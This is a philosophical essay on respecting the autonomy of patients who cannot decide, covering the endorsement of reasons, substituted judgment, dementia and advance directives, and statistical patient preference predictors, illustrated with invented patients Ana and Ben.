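*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt's and Bratman's replies to the regress as structural, and Dworkin's, Christman's and Mele's as procedural. A procedural condition deals with many cases of manipulation, but it does not completely escape the regress. Very thorough indoctrination would leave its victim approving of it, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her judgements about herself may be as tainted as her ordinary choices. Christman can reply that such indoctrination inhibits reflection, but he must then explain which influences inhibit reflection and which, like a good teacher, make it possible. Hyun (1999) must explain a similar distinction in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, because he requires authentic values to have a history free of coercion and manipulation.

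On one view, an influence undermines autonomy when it makes people less able to recognise the reasons there really are. Susan Wolf, for example, thinks that responsible agents must be able to form and revise their values by appreciating what is true and good. This view explains why brainwashing is worse than schooling, but it is risky for a doctor to apply. A doctor who thought that Ana's religion had blinded her to her reasons for living could disregard her religion and still claim to respect her autonomy. Christman's test leaves less room for that because it depends on what Ana would reject, which is a reason to prefer it here even though it cannot catch every case.

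### Being ready to answer

The woman in Enoch's example who goes hungry for her husband's sake would also accept his appetite as a good reason for doing so. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), Westlund approaches such cases by looking at how a person treats challenges. On Westlund's account, an autonomous person expects herself to respond when others legitimately ask her to justify what she does. A deeply deferential person may be able to follow objections and construct arguments, but she treats every challenge to her commitments as a question for someone else.

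So we might ask the hungry woman why her husband should have a second helping when she has had nothing. She governs herself by her commitment if she takes the question as hers to answer, even if her answer is poor, but not if she can only tell us to ask him. Westlund requires only that people be open to the possibility that they cannot defend their commitments. Most people hold some values that nobody has questioned, and she thinks these are still their own if they would be open to rethinking them.

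That result is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Enoch that, because of injustice, the woman's preference is not her own. Westlund says that a troubling history becomes "domesticated" once a person holds herself answerable for the commitments that came out of it. *Answerability*, a chapter defending the view that external circumstances partly determine autonomy, replies that readiness to answer may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. The chapter is probably right that Westlund's condition cannot show whether a woman had decent alternatives. But the condition does depend on something a relative could know, namely whether she ever gave her own reasons or only passed on her husband's.

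### The endorsement test

These theories concern a person's own motives. To apply them to a decision that somebody else makes, we can state the endorsement test as follows:

> A decision D, made for a person P on ground R, passes if, under conditions C, P would accept R as a good reason for D.

Others have proposed similar requirements, though not in these words. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, attribute a stricter one to the philosopher Stephen John. In its strong form, it lets decision-makers use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account, or would have, in making treatment decisions. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), a study of how to show that an automated voice agent for healthcare is ethically acceptable, breaks respect for autonomy into five goals. Two of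 these are that the agent bases its decisions on features people would consider salient, and that it does not unduly nudge them into behaviour they would not rationally endorse.

If a hospital withholds Ana's ventilator to save money and writes "religious objection" in her notes, the test applies to saving money, because that was the hospital's actual reason. But R does not include every background motive. A waiter brings the fish because the customer ordered it, and that is still his reason even if he took the job only to pay the rent.

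To accept R, P must believe that it is true and that it supports D. Once Ben knew who pays the bills, he would no longer believe what worried him about them. P must also give R enough weight. Ana might agree that the ward's shortage of ventilators is a reason to give hers to someone else, but not think it a strong enough reason to let her die. Acceptance also means more than admitting that a motive is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "identifying" with a desire can mean either acknowledging it or approving of it. The man who is terrified of needles would acknowledge that fear explains his refusal, but he might not approve of a doctor who let him die because of it.

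Unlike John's requirement, the test allows decision-makers to use reasons that P would not have used herself. Ana would be unlikely to refuse a ventilator just because her sister thought she should. But she might accept a doctor withholding it for that reason if the doctor had nobody else to ask.

Conditions C are what P knows and the state she is in when we imagine her considering R. At a minimum, she should know the relevant facts, be able to think clearly, and not be under the influence of someone who has trained her to agree. Choosing C is especially difficult for a patient who cannot answer, because the test then depends on hypothetical endorsement, which she would give under C but has not given. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly argues that predicted preferences differ in kind from those a patient has deliberately formed, reflected on and authorised others to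 use.

The regress is a smaller problem for the test than for the theories behind it. The test requires a person's acceptance of the reasons to come from her own values, but she doesn't also have to accept her acceptance, and so on. Watson's account gives a reasonable place to stop. Manipulation is a more serious problem, since a value that somebody instilled in her can lead her to accept almost anything. The test should therefore include Christman's conditions.

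### Outcome, reason and method

A person can endorse what someone decides for her, the reason for the decision, or the method used to reach it. People often accept a method without accepting its results. Someone who appoints her brother as surrogate may know that he will sometimes get things wrong and still want him to decide. Earp and colleagues credit a related point to the philosopher Mainz, who argues that patients have preferences about how others work out what they want and decide for them, as well as about treatment. A survey in *Position* (2026) tells people to assume that several AI systems are equally accurate and asks whether they would rather rely on one that reasons as humans do, one that reasons like a machine, or one that hides its process. Since accuracy is held equal, anyone who has a preference cares about something besides how often the system is right.

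In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the outcome of a decision from the reason for it experimentally. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. For a participant who puts family first, one advisor recommended family time because being present is how parents care for their children. Another recommended family time because it would leave the parent free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would support the family.

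When asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often chose the one that reasoned from their values but reached the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, about ten percentage points more than the advisor that shared only their decision and eight more than the one that shared both their values and their decision. When Park and colleagues gave the advisors new tasks, preferences shifted towards the advisor that shared both. Participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

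So people respond to reasons and decisions separately. The study is weaker evidence about endorsement, because the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. A participant who ranked family first might still have wanted the promotion, and chosen the third advisor because she agreed with everything it said. People may also consult an advisor to hear another side, which is not what they want from someone who decides for them.

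In every case, nobody puts Ana or Ben on the ventilator. The table shows whether, if they knew the facts, they would endorse that outcome, the reason for it and the method. The second row adds an invented doctor who relies only on his own opinion that a life on a machine is worthless.

| Who decides, and on what ground | Outcome | Reason | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's sister, because of Ana's faith | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Ana trusts her sister |
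| A doctor, because he thinks Ana's life would be worthless | Yes | No | No |
| Ana's doctors, because the predictor says patients like her refuse | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| A doctor who heard Ben worrying, to spare his children the bills | Unknown | No | Perhaps |
| Ben's doctors, because the predictor says patients like him refuse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The doctor in the second row gets the outcome right for a reason that Ana would reject. She has never thought that helpless people's lives are worthless, and might find the idea blasphemous. Like the administrator who was short of ventilators, this doctor would have ignored a patient who wanted one, so a preference theorist can criticise him too. The two views differ more clearly if he withholds ventilators only from patients who would refuse them, but does so because he thinks that anyone who would refuse must have a worthless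 life. His decisions then depend on his patients' preferences and always match them. Ana could still object that he let her die out of contempt, and the preference view can't account for that objection.

In the fourth row, the doctor listens to Ben's worries and acts on exactly what Ben said. Ben would have little reason to complain about that, though he might ask why the doctor didn't check who pays.

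### Choices made without much thought

Most people choose without examining their motives, so a test that asks for endorsement can seem to fit few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that theories of critical reflection portray the autonomous person as a cold, detached calculator and neglect the emotions that tie people to what they value. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concedes that such theories appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting can itself disturb a moral commitment. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that requiring only a little self-appraisal invites counterexamples, while requiring a lot would leave too few people autonomous. It concludes that no procedure of reflection can confer autonomy, and that people are autonomous when their actions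 flow from their substantive commitments.

The endorsement test can allow for most of this because it does not require P to have reflected on anything. It depends on what she would accept, and whoever decides for her must find a ground. Bratman says of his own theory that people who are able to step back and reflect need not always be doing so. P also need not be able to come up with R herself. Ana may never have put her view of death into words, but if her sister said, "She thinks there is a time to stop fighting it," Ana might recognise at once that she had always believed this.

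The worry about disturbing a commitment is harder to dismiss. If somebody pressed a widower to justify visiting his wife's grave every Sunday, he might mention fresh air and begin to feel foolish. That would not show that the visits were never really his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt argues in his later work that caring about something may be a brute fact that no assessment supports. Frankfurt expects that he would go on loving his children, and would not feel alienated from that love, even if he somehow concluded that it was undesirable to seek their well-being. "She was his wife" can therefore be a reason the widower accepts, even if he has nothing to add to it. Conditions C should let him recognise what he cares about without requiring him to justify it.

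Other people refuse treatment without giving a reason. A patient with capacity may say "I just don't want it", and her doctors must accept that. The endorsement test does not limit her right to refuse, because it applies only to decisions that others make for her. If she later falls unconscious, her doctors can withhold the treatment because she didn't want it, and she would presumably endorse that reason.

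People do not always accept "she didn't want it" as a ground for a decision. The endorsed-reasons view therefore still differs from a preference theory, though a preference theorist might object that this ground is available in every case. Watson denies that wanting something automatically gives a person a reason to do it, and his squash player, who wants to hit his opponent, would not thank a friend who did it for him. If Ben's doctors said that they withheld the ventilator because he didn't want it, he could answer that he had refused only because of the bills. The patient who just didn't want it could not answer that way.

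## Can endorsement be tested when the person cannot answer?

Ben cannot give that answer, because he is unconscious. We know what he would say about the bills only because he is an invented patient. Anyone who applies the endorsement test to a real patient in his condition has to imagine the patient's answer, and there are several reasons to distrust the result. An answer that nobody gave may have no authority. There may be no single answer the patient would give. And if dementia has changed the patient, it may be unclear whether to imagine the answer of the person she is now or the person she was before.

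### Agreement that nobody gave

The best-known attack on imagined agreement is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). (Gerald Dworkin, who proposed procedural independence, is a different philosopher.) Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would agree on them if they had to choose without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied that such an agreement would bind nobody, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract, by contrast, is a reason to hold people to its terms even if one of them misjudged his interests when he signed.

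Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The second player might well have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game. But that shows only that the proposal is fair, which the first player could have argued without mentioning any agreement. If the second player would have agreed only because he was desperate to play, it does not show even that. Similarly, a court should not make a man sell a painting for $100 on Wednesday just because he might have sold it at that price on Monday, before he learned its value.

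Dworkin allows one exception, a medical case. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. If he would have consented, his will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

The exception fits Ana, whose will was inclined against the ventilator when she had her stroke. It is awkward for Ben, whose will was inclined the same way only because he was mistaken about who would pay the bills. The exception seems to favour acting on that mistake. If the doctors instead rely on what he would accept if he knew who pays, they are using conditions he was never in, which is what Dworkin objected to in Rawls. Yet Ben's refusal also resembles the price the owner would have taken on Monday. Ben would have refused only out of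 ignorance, and it seems wrong to hold him to that.

Courts used imagined agreement long before this debate. In early nineteenth-century England, a court could spend an incapacitated person's money only for that person's own benefit, so it could not help a relative in need even if the person would clearly have wanted it to. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces the substituted judgment standard to cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), in which courts avoided this rule by considering how the person would have wanted to use the money. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) adds that courts sometimes asked what this particular "lunatic" would have done and sometimes what any reasonable one would have done. Answering the second question required little evidence about the person, and the people who wanted it answered were often the relatives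 who stood to receive the money.

Enoch grants that imagined consent cannot give anyone the final say, just as a thirsty man cannot drink water that would have been there under other conditions. But he argues that whether imagined consent is an adequate substitute depends on why we wanted actual consent, and that it can still help keep people's treatment in line with their deep commitments. To show this, he compares his unconscious Christian Scientist with an unconscious patient who would happily have accepted a transfusion. Neither has consented, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. If transfusing the Christian Scientist still seems more troubling, the natural explanation is that she would have refused.

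A subtler worry is that imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. If a patient would consent because she wants to go on living, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch accepts that the justification goes back to reasons like this one, but denies that this makes the consent redundant. He compares it to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and if any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, a Jehovah's Witness and a Christian Scientist have different grounds for refusing blood, but the doctor has the same reason for holding back in both cases, which is that the refusal comes from a deep commitment of the patient's.

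Ana believes that God forbids people to prolong their dying, and she has built her life around that belief. The endorsement test allows her doctors to act on those facts without sharing her belief, so an atheist can apply it.

Hypothetical consent does not guarantee hypothetical endorsement. In an example Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague who is away would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. He would have said yes, but he does not accept that as a good reason for borrowing the book. A patient could feel the same way about her treatment, although she would have less cause for resentment if nobody could have asked her.

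Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, challenge substituted judgment by arguing that the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices do not carry over to choices they never made. Choosing for oneself often feels good, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state feels nothing. Parents let children decide things so that they learn how to decide, but a man with advanced dementia learns nothing when his relatives follow a choice he would have made. Broström and Johansson think they have shifted the burden of proof to anyone who justifies substituted judgment by the patient's right to self-determination, though they do not claim to have refuted this standard view.

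Their argument is convincing for autonomy in the sense of making one's own choices, which is the only sense they apply it to. They mention but set aside another sense, in which autonomy is about letting a person's deepest values inform decisions. Enoch's defense of imagined consent relies on roughly this second sense, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

Broström's thesis also justifies substituted judgment in a different way, as an expression of respect. A stranger who considers what the patient would have wanted makes a symbolic gesture of respect towards her. A close relative may be unable to stop treating her as someone whose view counts. Either will try to get the answer right, but on this account a wrong answer does the patient no harm in itself. This is hard to accept in a case like Ana's. If her sister honestly misremembered what Ana believed and kept her on a ventilator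 for years, the sister would have acted respectfully, but Ana would still be living in a way she thought wrong.

### What would Ben have decided?

Even if imagined answers carry some weight, the decision-maker has to find out what they are. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the usual instruction to surrogates, to decide as the patient would have decided if competent, gives them little or no guidance. It doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, what she believes and values at that moment, what mood she is in or what is happening around her, and each of these could change her decision.

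Some critics had already taken the formula more literally. If a woman who has had a stroke were competent, perhaps she would never have had the stroke, and a healthy woman would see no point in taking drugs for one. In 1999, Deborah Barnbaum answered an objection of this kind from Edward Wierenga by proposing that we imagine the competent patient choosing what should happen to her in her actual condition. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* accepts that this may avoid the problem, but finds that supporters of the approach have not understood the moral purpose of substituted judgment well enough. Barnbaum's proposal also leaves open what the competent patient believes and whether she is frightened.

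*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* reviews the ways of filling the gap that Broström, Johansson and Nielsen considered. We could imagine the patient when she last had capacity, but many people lose it slowly, so she may already have been reasoning badly. We could imagine her at the height of her powers, but her circumstances then may have little in common with those now. We could imagine her deciding in her most characteristic way, but someone who was mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically have failed to decide. Or we could imagine her under ideal conditions, or under a mixture of conditions from different times in her life. Then we would be following the choice of someone who never existed, and it is hard to see how that preserves the real patient's autonomy.

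A single belief can change Ben's answer. If a nurse told him who pays the bills, he might accept the ventilator. If she then described what months on a ventilator are like, he might refuse again, this time for his own sake. If his daughter then mentioned that she was pregnant, he might want to hold on until the birth. All of these facts could be true, and the formula does not specify which of them to include.

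Harsanyi's definition of true preferences assumes that the person has all the relevant facts. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati each criticised theories that define what is good for a person by what she would want if fully informed. Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all the knowledge needed to compare the lives open to a person. Some of that knowledge comes only from living a life, and some lives depend on not knowing others. Someone who knew from experience what it is like never to have doubted God could not also remember years of contented atheism. Rosati argued that so much information would change a person's character, and that the actual person might have no reason to treat this altered self as an authority on how she should live.

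A test of endorsement can take account of the actual person by asking what an ideally informed version of her would advise others to do to her as she is. Enoch mentions this approach for the case of the absent colleague, whose better-informed self would know that he resents people borrowing his books without asking. The approach does not answer Sobel's or Rosati's objections, because the adviser still has to absorb all that information and may have different values afterward.

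The endorsement test can work with less information because it examines one reason at a time. To find out whether Ben would accept "the bills would bankrupt his children" as a reason to withhold the ventilator, we may need only to imagine telling him who pays. No other fact about ventilators or grandchildren would make that reason a good one. The test can therefore rule out a bad reason even when the question of what he would have chosen has no answer.

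It helps less with choosing a treatment. Ben might accept "he would be miserable on a ventilator" as a reason to withhold it and "he would want to live until the birth" as a reason to provide it. How much weight he gave each could depend on whether we imagine him calm or terrified. Enoch describes a similar case, in which a man is deeply committed to Christian Science but would give in and ask for a transfusion if he were awake and in danger of dying. Enoch would clearly give it to him if he did ask. When the man is unconscious, his commitment counts against the transfusion, and the fact that he would probably give in counts in favour of it. Enoch is not sure what to say about this case, but suspects that both matter.

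*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes that a surrogate ask what she would decide herself if the patient's values were her own, which avoids the need to reconstruct his state of mind. The article describes Phil, a retired philosopher who cared about intellectual inquiry and his family, and who became so anxious in old age that he avoided even minor decisions. A stroke leaves him permanently unconscious on a respirator. A surrogate who tries to predict his choice has to pick between the younger Phil, who would probably have wanted the respirator stopped, and the older Phil, who would have found the decision too daunting. His daughter instead imagines caring about what he cared about, reasons through the decision herself and stops the respirator.

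This removes the need to choose Phil's mood for him. But values seldom settle a decision by themselves, and a more cautious daughter with the same information might have left the respirator on. A referee also suggested that the older Phil might have come to value security above everything. The article's answer is that his daughter should then decide by that new value. So she would still need to know whether his anxiety had changed his values or only made them harder to act on.

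### Dementia and the earlier self

Dementia can separate a person's past from her present much more sharply than anxiety did for Phil. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like a random order and did not seem to remember people's names. She was cheerful and plainly enjoyed her life. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive before she became ill, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concluded that her doctors should follow it.

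His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as avoiding pain or enjoying a meal. Critical interests concern what gives a person's life meaning, such as raising a family well or doing good work. Margo's painting serves her experiential interests. If she thought a long decline would spoil the life she had made, antibiotics that prolong the decline go against her critical interests. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already pointed out that what is best for a patient with dementia at the time may not make his life as a whole better.

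Dworkin also argued from autonomy, which he thought protects people's capacity to live "out of a distinctive sense of their own character", a phrase *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* quotes from his book. He rejected the view that we should respect others' choices because everyone is the best judge of his own interests, since many people go on smoking although they know it is bad for them. Someone with advanced dementia has lost the capacity that autonomy protects, so in his view her present wishes do not have the same claim on us as the ones she formed while she had it. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought it crueller to ignore Margo's directive than to let her die.

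Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, disagrees, arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. Dresser and John Robertson had earlier raised a more radical objection, which Broström summarises. If dementia changes someone so much that she is no longer the same person, the directive is not an exercise of self-determination, because its author has given instructions about somebody else. Dworkin recognised that his position depends on rejecting this objection, since Margo can have a stake in what happens during her dementia only if that period is part of her own life.

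Dresser's milder objection is more persuasive, and the endorsement test helps show when it applies. Suppose Margo signed the directive because she expected dementia to be miserable. She was mistaken, as Ben was. Her reason for being allowed to die no longer holds, and her earlier self would probably admit this if she could see how cheerful she became. But suppose she signed because she could not bear her children to remember her as someone who no longer knew their names. Her cheerfulness does not correct any error in that reason. Dworkin's position is most plausible in this second case, but a directive that gives only instructions does not show which reason she had.

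Agnieszka Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments: she argues that some patients with dementia can still form critical interests, and she questions his assumptions about their capacity for autonomy. In her view, a patient who cannot survey her life as a whole or plan how to achieve anything may still value some things rather than merely want them. In one of her examples, a patient badly wants a new truck and does not realise that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. A helper can supply the reasoning he has lost. She might try to persuade him and, if that failed, refuse to buy the truck because of something he still cares about.

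Jaworska's argument does not apply to every patient. Margo's doctors would have to spend time with her to learn whether she still valued things or only enjoyed them. Even if a patient has some capacity to value, that does not show that her former values no longer count. *Remaining True to Ourselves* rejects that inference, as well as the view that past attitudes can never affect what is good for someone now. It defends a "Revision Model", on which a patient's former values can still bear on her interests while she values other things. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues against Dworkin that patients with dementia have some right to make choices in the present, because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. Carter adapts Christman's account of authenticity to replace the clash between autonomy and beneficence with the single principle of determining what is authentic to the patient.

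The endorsement test cannot settle this dispute neutrally, because its conditions require us to imagine the patient thinking clearly. That is harmless for someone who is unconscious after a stroke, since she has no present point of view to displace. But imagining Margo thinking clearly means imagining her without dementia, which gives us someone close to the woman who signed the directive. The test would then favour Dworkin's position before anyone had considered Margo as she is now. For a patient who still values things, it would be fairer to follow Jaworska's example, correcting the patient's factual mistakes and helping with her reasoning while leaving her present values in place. This would show what her present self would accept, but not whether her present self should prevail over her earlier one.

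### Choosing the life the patient valued

Phillips and Wendler try to keep substituted judgment without relying on what the patient would have decided. Under their endorsed life approach, a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on other people's lives. Imagining what she would decide is still a useful rule of thumb, since people usually choose in line with what they value. But a surrogate should drop the rule when it would reproduce what the patient herself regarded as a mistake. For example, a surrogate does not respect a man who often misjudged probabilities by repeating that error on his behalf.

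The approach uses a wide range of evidence. A surrogate might know that her mother valued living independently, cared more about the quality of her experiences than about how long they lasted, or believed in fighting on when the odds were poor. She should also consider how her mother felt about the choices she had made. Phillips and Wendler describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions and ignored their interests. He always regretted it afterwards and apologised. A surrogate who followed his past decisions would also ignore his family's interests, while one who noticed the apologies would consider them, because that is how he wanted to live.

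Daniel Brudney thinks that a surrogate should continue the life the patient actually led, and should weigh this against the patient's best interests and other people's. Phillips and Wendler instead treat the life a person led only as evidence of the life she valued. They also distinguish their approach from Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder's, in which the surrogate promotes the patient's interests in light of her values. For a Jehovah's Witness who very much wanted a life without blood products, the endorsed life approach rules out a transfusion. Phillips and Wendler argue that Sulmasy and Snyder's model might permit one if he were young and had many years to gain. The model's proponents replied that the two approaches differ little and that Phillips and Wendler had misrepresented their views.

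The endorsed life approach largely escapes the objection about authority. Phillips and Wendler concede that if an unconscious patient gave no instructions, nobody can respect her liberty in the sense of leaving the decision to her. They rely instead on the fact that she actually valued a certain kind of life, so Dworkin's complaint about contracts that nobody signed does not apply. The approach gives patients only what Phillips and Wendler call indirect control, but nobody can offer Ana more. Her sister can point to what Ana said and did for years without claiming that Ana has agreed to anything.

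Imagined choices still matter, however. As Enoch observes, having a commitment partly means being disposed to act in certain ways, and a disposition concerns what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. A surrogate may want to know whether her mother valued independence above survival or only above comfort. If her mother never had to choose between independence and survival, the surrogate has to imagine which she would have chosen.

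The approach gives less help with Margo. Phillips and Wendler limit it to patients who once had capacity and who either cannot express a view or do not object to their surrogate's decision, setting aside those who voice wishes of their own. Margo might not object if her doctors withheld antibiotics, since she might not understand what they were doing, and the approach would then apply to her. When a patient's values have changed, Phillips and Wendler tell surrogates to follow the ones she held when she last had capacity and to disregard any she had abandoned by then. They think that an illness almost never turns a patient into a literally different person. Margo's surrogate would therefore follow her earlier values, although she is as cheerful as ever. Phillips and Wendler thus side with Dworkin about patients who are too confused to protest, without answering Jaworska's claim that some of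 them may still value things.

Phillips and Wendler accept that a person's values often do not determine a single right choice. People pick between favourite restaurants, or between pairs of socks, without their values favouring either one. Others should respect whatever a person with capacity picks, but once she has lost capacity, there is no point in predicting which socks she would have put on. A surrogate may likewise find that several treatments fit equally well with the life the patient valued, and Phillips and Wendler suggest that knowing this may ease the surrogate's burden.

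The same seems true of Ben, given how little anyone knows about him, although a decision about a ventilator matters more than one about socks. If his doctors know about his worry over the bills and his concern for his children, they can discard the worry. The concern is part of the life he valued, but it might favour either sparing his children months of hospital visits or giving them more time with him. If the doctors can find out nothing else about him, they could give him a reason he would recognise for either course if they chose it out of concern for his children, but not if they chose it because of the bills.

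## Does a statistical prediction of a patient's choice respect the patient?

Doctors who know as little about a patient's values as they know about Ben's may still know what similar patients tend to choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) proposed a population-based treatment indicator, a database for predicting treatment choices in such cases. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. They discussed the ethical questions in a companion paper the same year.

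### How the predictor would work

Rid and Wendler would start by surveying a representative sample of adults in a region such as the United States. Each person would answer 110 to 130 questions, 83 of them about the person answering. Some of these cover plain facts, including age, gender, race, place of birth, income and health insurance. Others cover health and mood, experience of hospitals, the importance of religion in the person's life, and attitudes to death. Six more cover general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality suffers.

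The rest of the survey describes 10 to 20 situations in which the person can no longer decide. Each description gives the patient's mental condition, the burden and risk of a treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each possible outcome. In one possible scenario, an unconscious patient could have very burdensome treatment, with a good chance of returning to good health, a low chance of surviving in poor condition for six to twelve months, and a slight chance of death. Without the treatment, she would receive palliative care and die. Respondents say whether they would want the treatment, and how strongly. The designers would also have to inform respondents and counter common psychological biases, so that the answers reflect considered preferences.

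A statistical model would then relate people's characteristics to their answers. Rid and Wendler imagine a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Her doctors would enter these facts, and the model would return a probability that she would want treatment. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) gives a simpler example in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*. If doctors know nothing about a patient, they can only divide their confidence equally between three possibilities: he prefers the first of two treatments, he prefers the second, or he doesn't mind. If they learn that he is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a college degree, and that 90% of such men prefer the first, they can be 90% confident that he does too. Sharadin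 leaves open how confident they should be before they act, but he thinks the threshold probably depends on how ill the patient is, the treatments' possible outcomes, and whether there is a surrogate to ask.

Rid and Wendler limit the predictor to cases where nobody knows what the patient would want and it is unclear which treatment would be best for her. They would make it part of the discussion between doctors and surrogates. A hospital could simply give relatives the prediction, follow it unless they object, or follow it even if they do. The 2007 proposal had already raised the possibility of using the prediction in place of a surrogate. A predictor that overrides relatives is plainly a stand-in system, and a predictor they can overrule could become one if exhausted families rarely object.

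The model's accuracy depends on the information doctors enter. Relatives can easily report a patient's age, gender and race. But they may not know how much she feared suffering, and may attribute their own religious attitudes to her, as Rid and Wendler point out. So the facts a hospital can enter most reliably are often the ones the patient would be least likely to mention if asked why she wanted a treatment.

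### Bare statistics

Sharadin compares the predictor to a well-known puzzle about evidence in court. A blue bus hits a woman's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city and a second company runs the rest, but a somewhat reliable witness blames the second company. Civil courts ask only which side has the stronger evidence, so it seems the woman should win against the first company. Yet most American courts would not find against it on these figures, and legal scholars generally agree that even 999 buses in 1,000 would not be enough. The courts want some evidence about this particular bus. A second witness who blamed the first company might satisfy them, even if that witness was so unreliable that the testimony should make everyone less confident that the first company was responsible.

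Sharadin then describes a use of the predictor that nobody defends. A patient has written an advance directive refusing palliative care, but her hospital provides it anyway because 99.94% of people like her want it. She can't easily complain that she is not getting what she wants. People sometimes misjudge their own preferences, and we can make the statistics strong enough that the model is a better guide to hers than her own directive. Many people will still feel that the hospital has wronged her. Sharadin offers one explanation, which we can set out as an argument:

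1. Someone who decides for a patient from group statistics alone treats her preferences as if her membership of the group had caused them.
2. Treating her preferences in this way ignores her capacity to form and revise them for reasons.
3. Respecting her autonomy requires recognising that capacity.
4. Therefore, deciding for her from group statistics alone fails to respect her autonomy.

Sharadin is inclined to think that the argument goes wrong at the start. He imagines learning that National Public Radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, and taking wine to a dinner host who listens to it. If he tells her, "I know you listen to NPR", she may feel insulted, because he seems to think that her taste is a mere by-product of her radio habits. But he need not think this, and he can remove the insult by explaining that he wanted to bring something she would like and had read about the correlation.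 He does not claim to have settled the matter, but he concludes that anyone who objects to bare statistics in the bus case should also object to them in hospital.

The bioethicists E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler answered six criticisms of the predictor in 2022, including this one. They argue that a fact can predict a choice without causing it. Birth in the American Midwest might predict that a patient would refuse aggressive treatment, perhaps because people there are more reluctant to burden others, and that reluctance is harder to measure than birthplace. They also reject the comparison with courts. A court presumes that the defendant is innocent or not liable, and the statistics are supposed to overturn that presumption. When nobody knows what a patient wants or what would be best for her, there is no presumption to overturn, so doctors should use all the evidence they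 have. That includes whatever her family knows, unless the hospital has decided to follow the prediction over the family's objections.

They are right that a statistical prediction does not deny anyone's capacity to choose for reasons. But the law sometimes presumes that treatment should continue. Missouri's courts discounted Nancy Cruzan's own words to a housemate, so they would hardly have accepted strangers' answers to a survey. The U.S. Supreme Court's point about mistakes also applies outside Missouri. If the doctors wrongly put Ana on a ventilator, they can take her off it when they learn more, but if they wrongly withhold it, she dies. Statistics alone therefore seem a better basis for starting treatment than for withholding it, at least when the treatment would not cause her great suffering.

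### Categories the patient would accept

The model's designers also have to choose which characteristics it uses. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, a commentary on a patient with nobody to speak for him, Sharadin (2019) calls this the problem of scope. The designers must then decide how to weigh the characteristics, and reasonable models may make different predictions. If one hospital's model includes place of birth and another's leaves it out, Ben could get a ventilator at one hospital but not the other, even though he and his values are the same.

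Stephen John, whose strict version of the endorsement test came up earlier, argues that the patient's understanding of herself should affect this choice. His example is Jane, who is elderly and has been an observant Catholic all her life. Her religion and her age both help predict what she would want, but she thinks that only her religion bears on how she should be treated. If a program used her religion to predict her choice in a complicated case she had never considered, she might be happy to use it herself to work out what she thinks. A prediction from her age would not help her in that way, even if it was just as accurate. Another woman, a Catholic in name only who campaigns for retired people, might accept a prediction from her age but not one from her religion. The argument runs as follows:

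1. Respecting the autonomy of a patient who can't decide includes working out what she would want from categories she would herself endorse for that purpose.
2. Most predictors will also use categories she would not endorse.
3. Therefore, relying on most predictors does not fully respect her autonomy, even when their predictions are correct.

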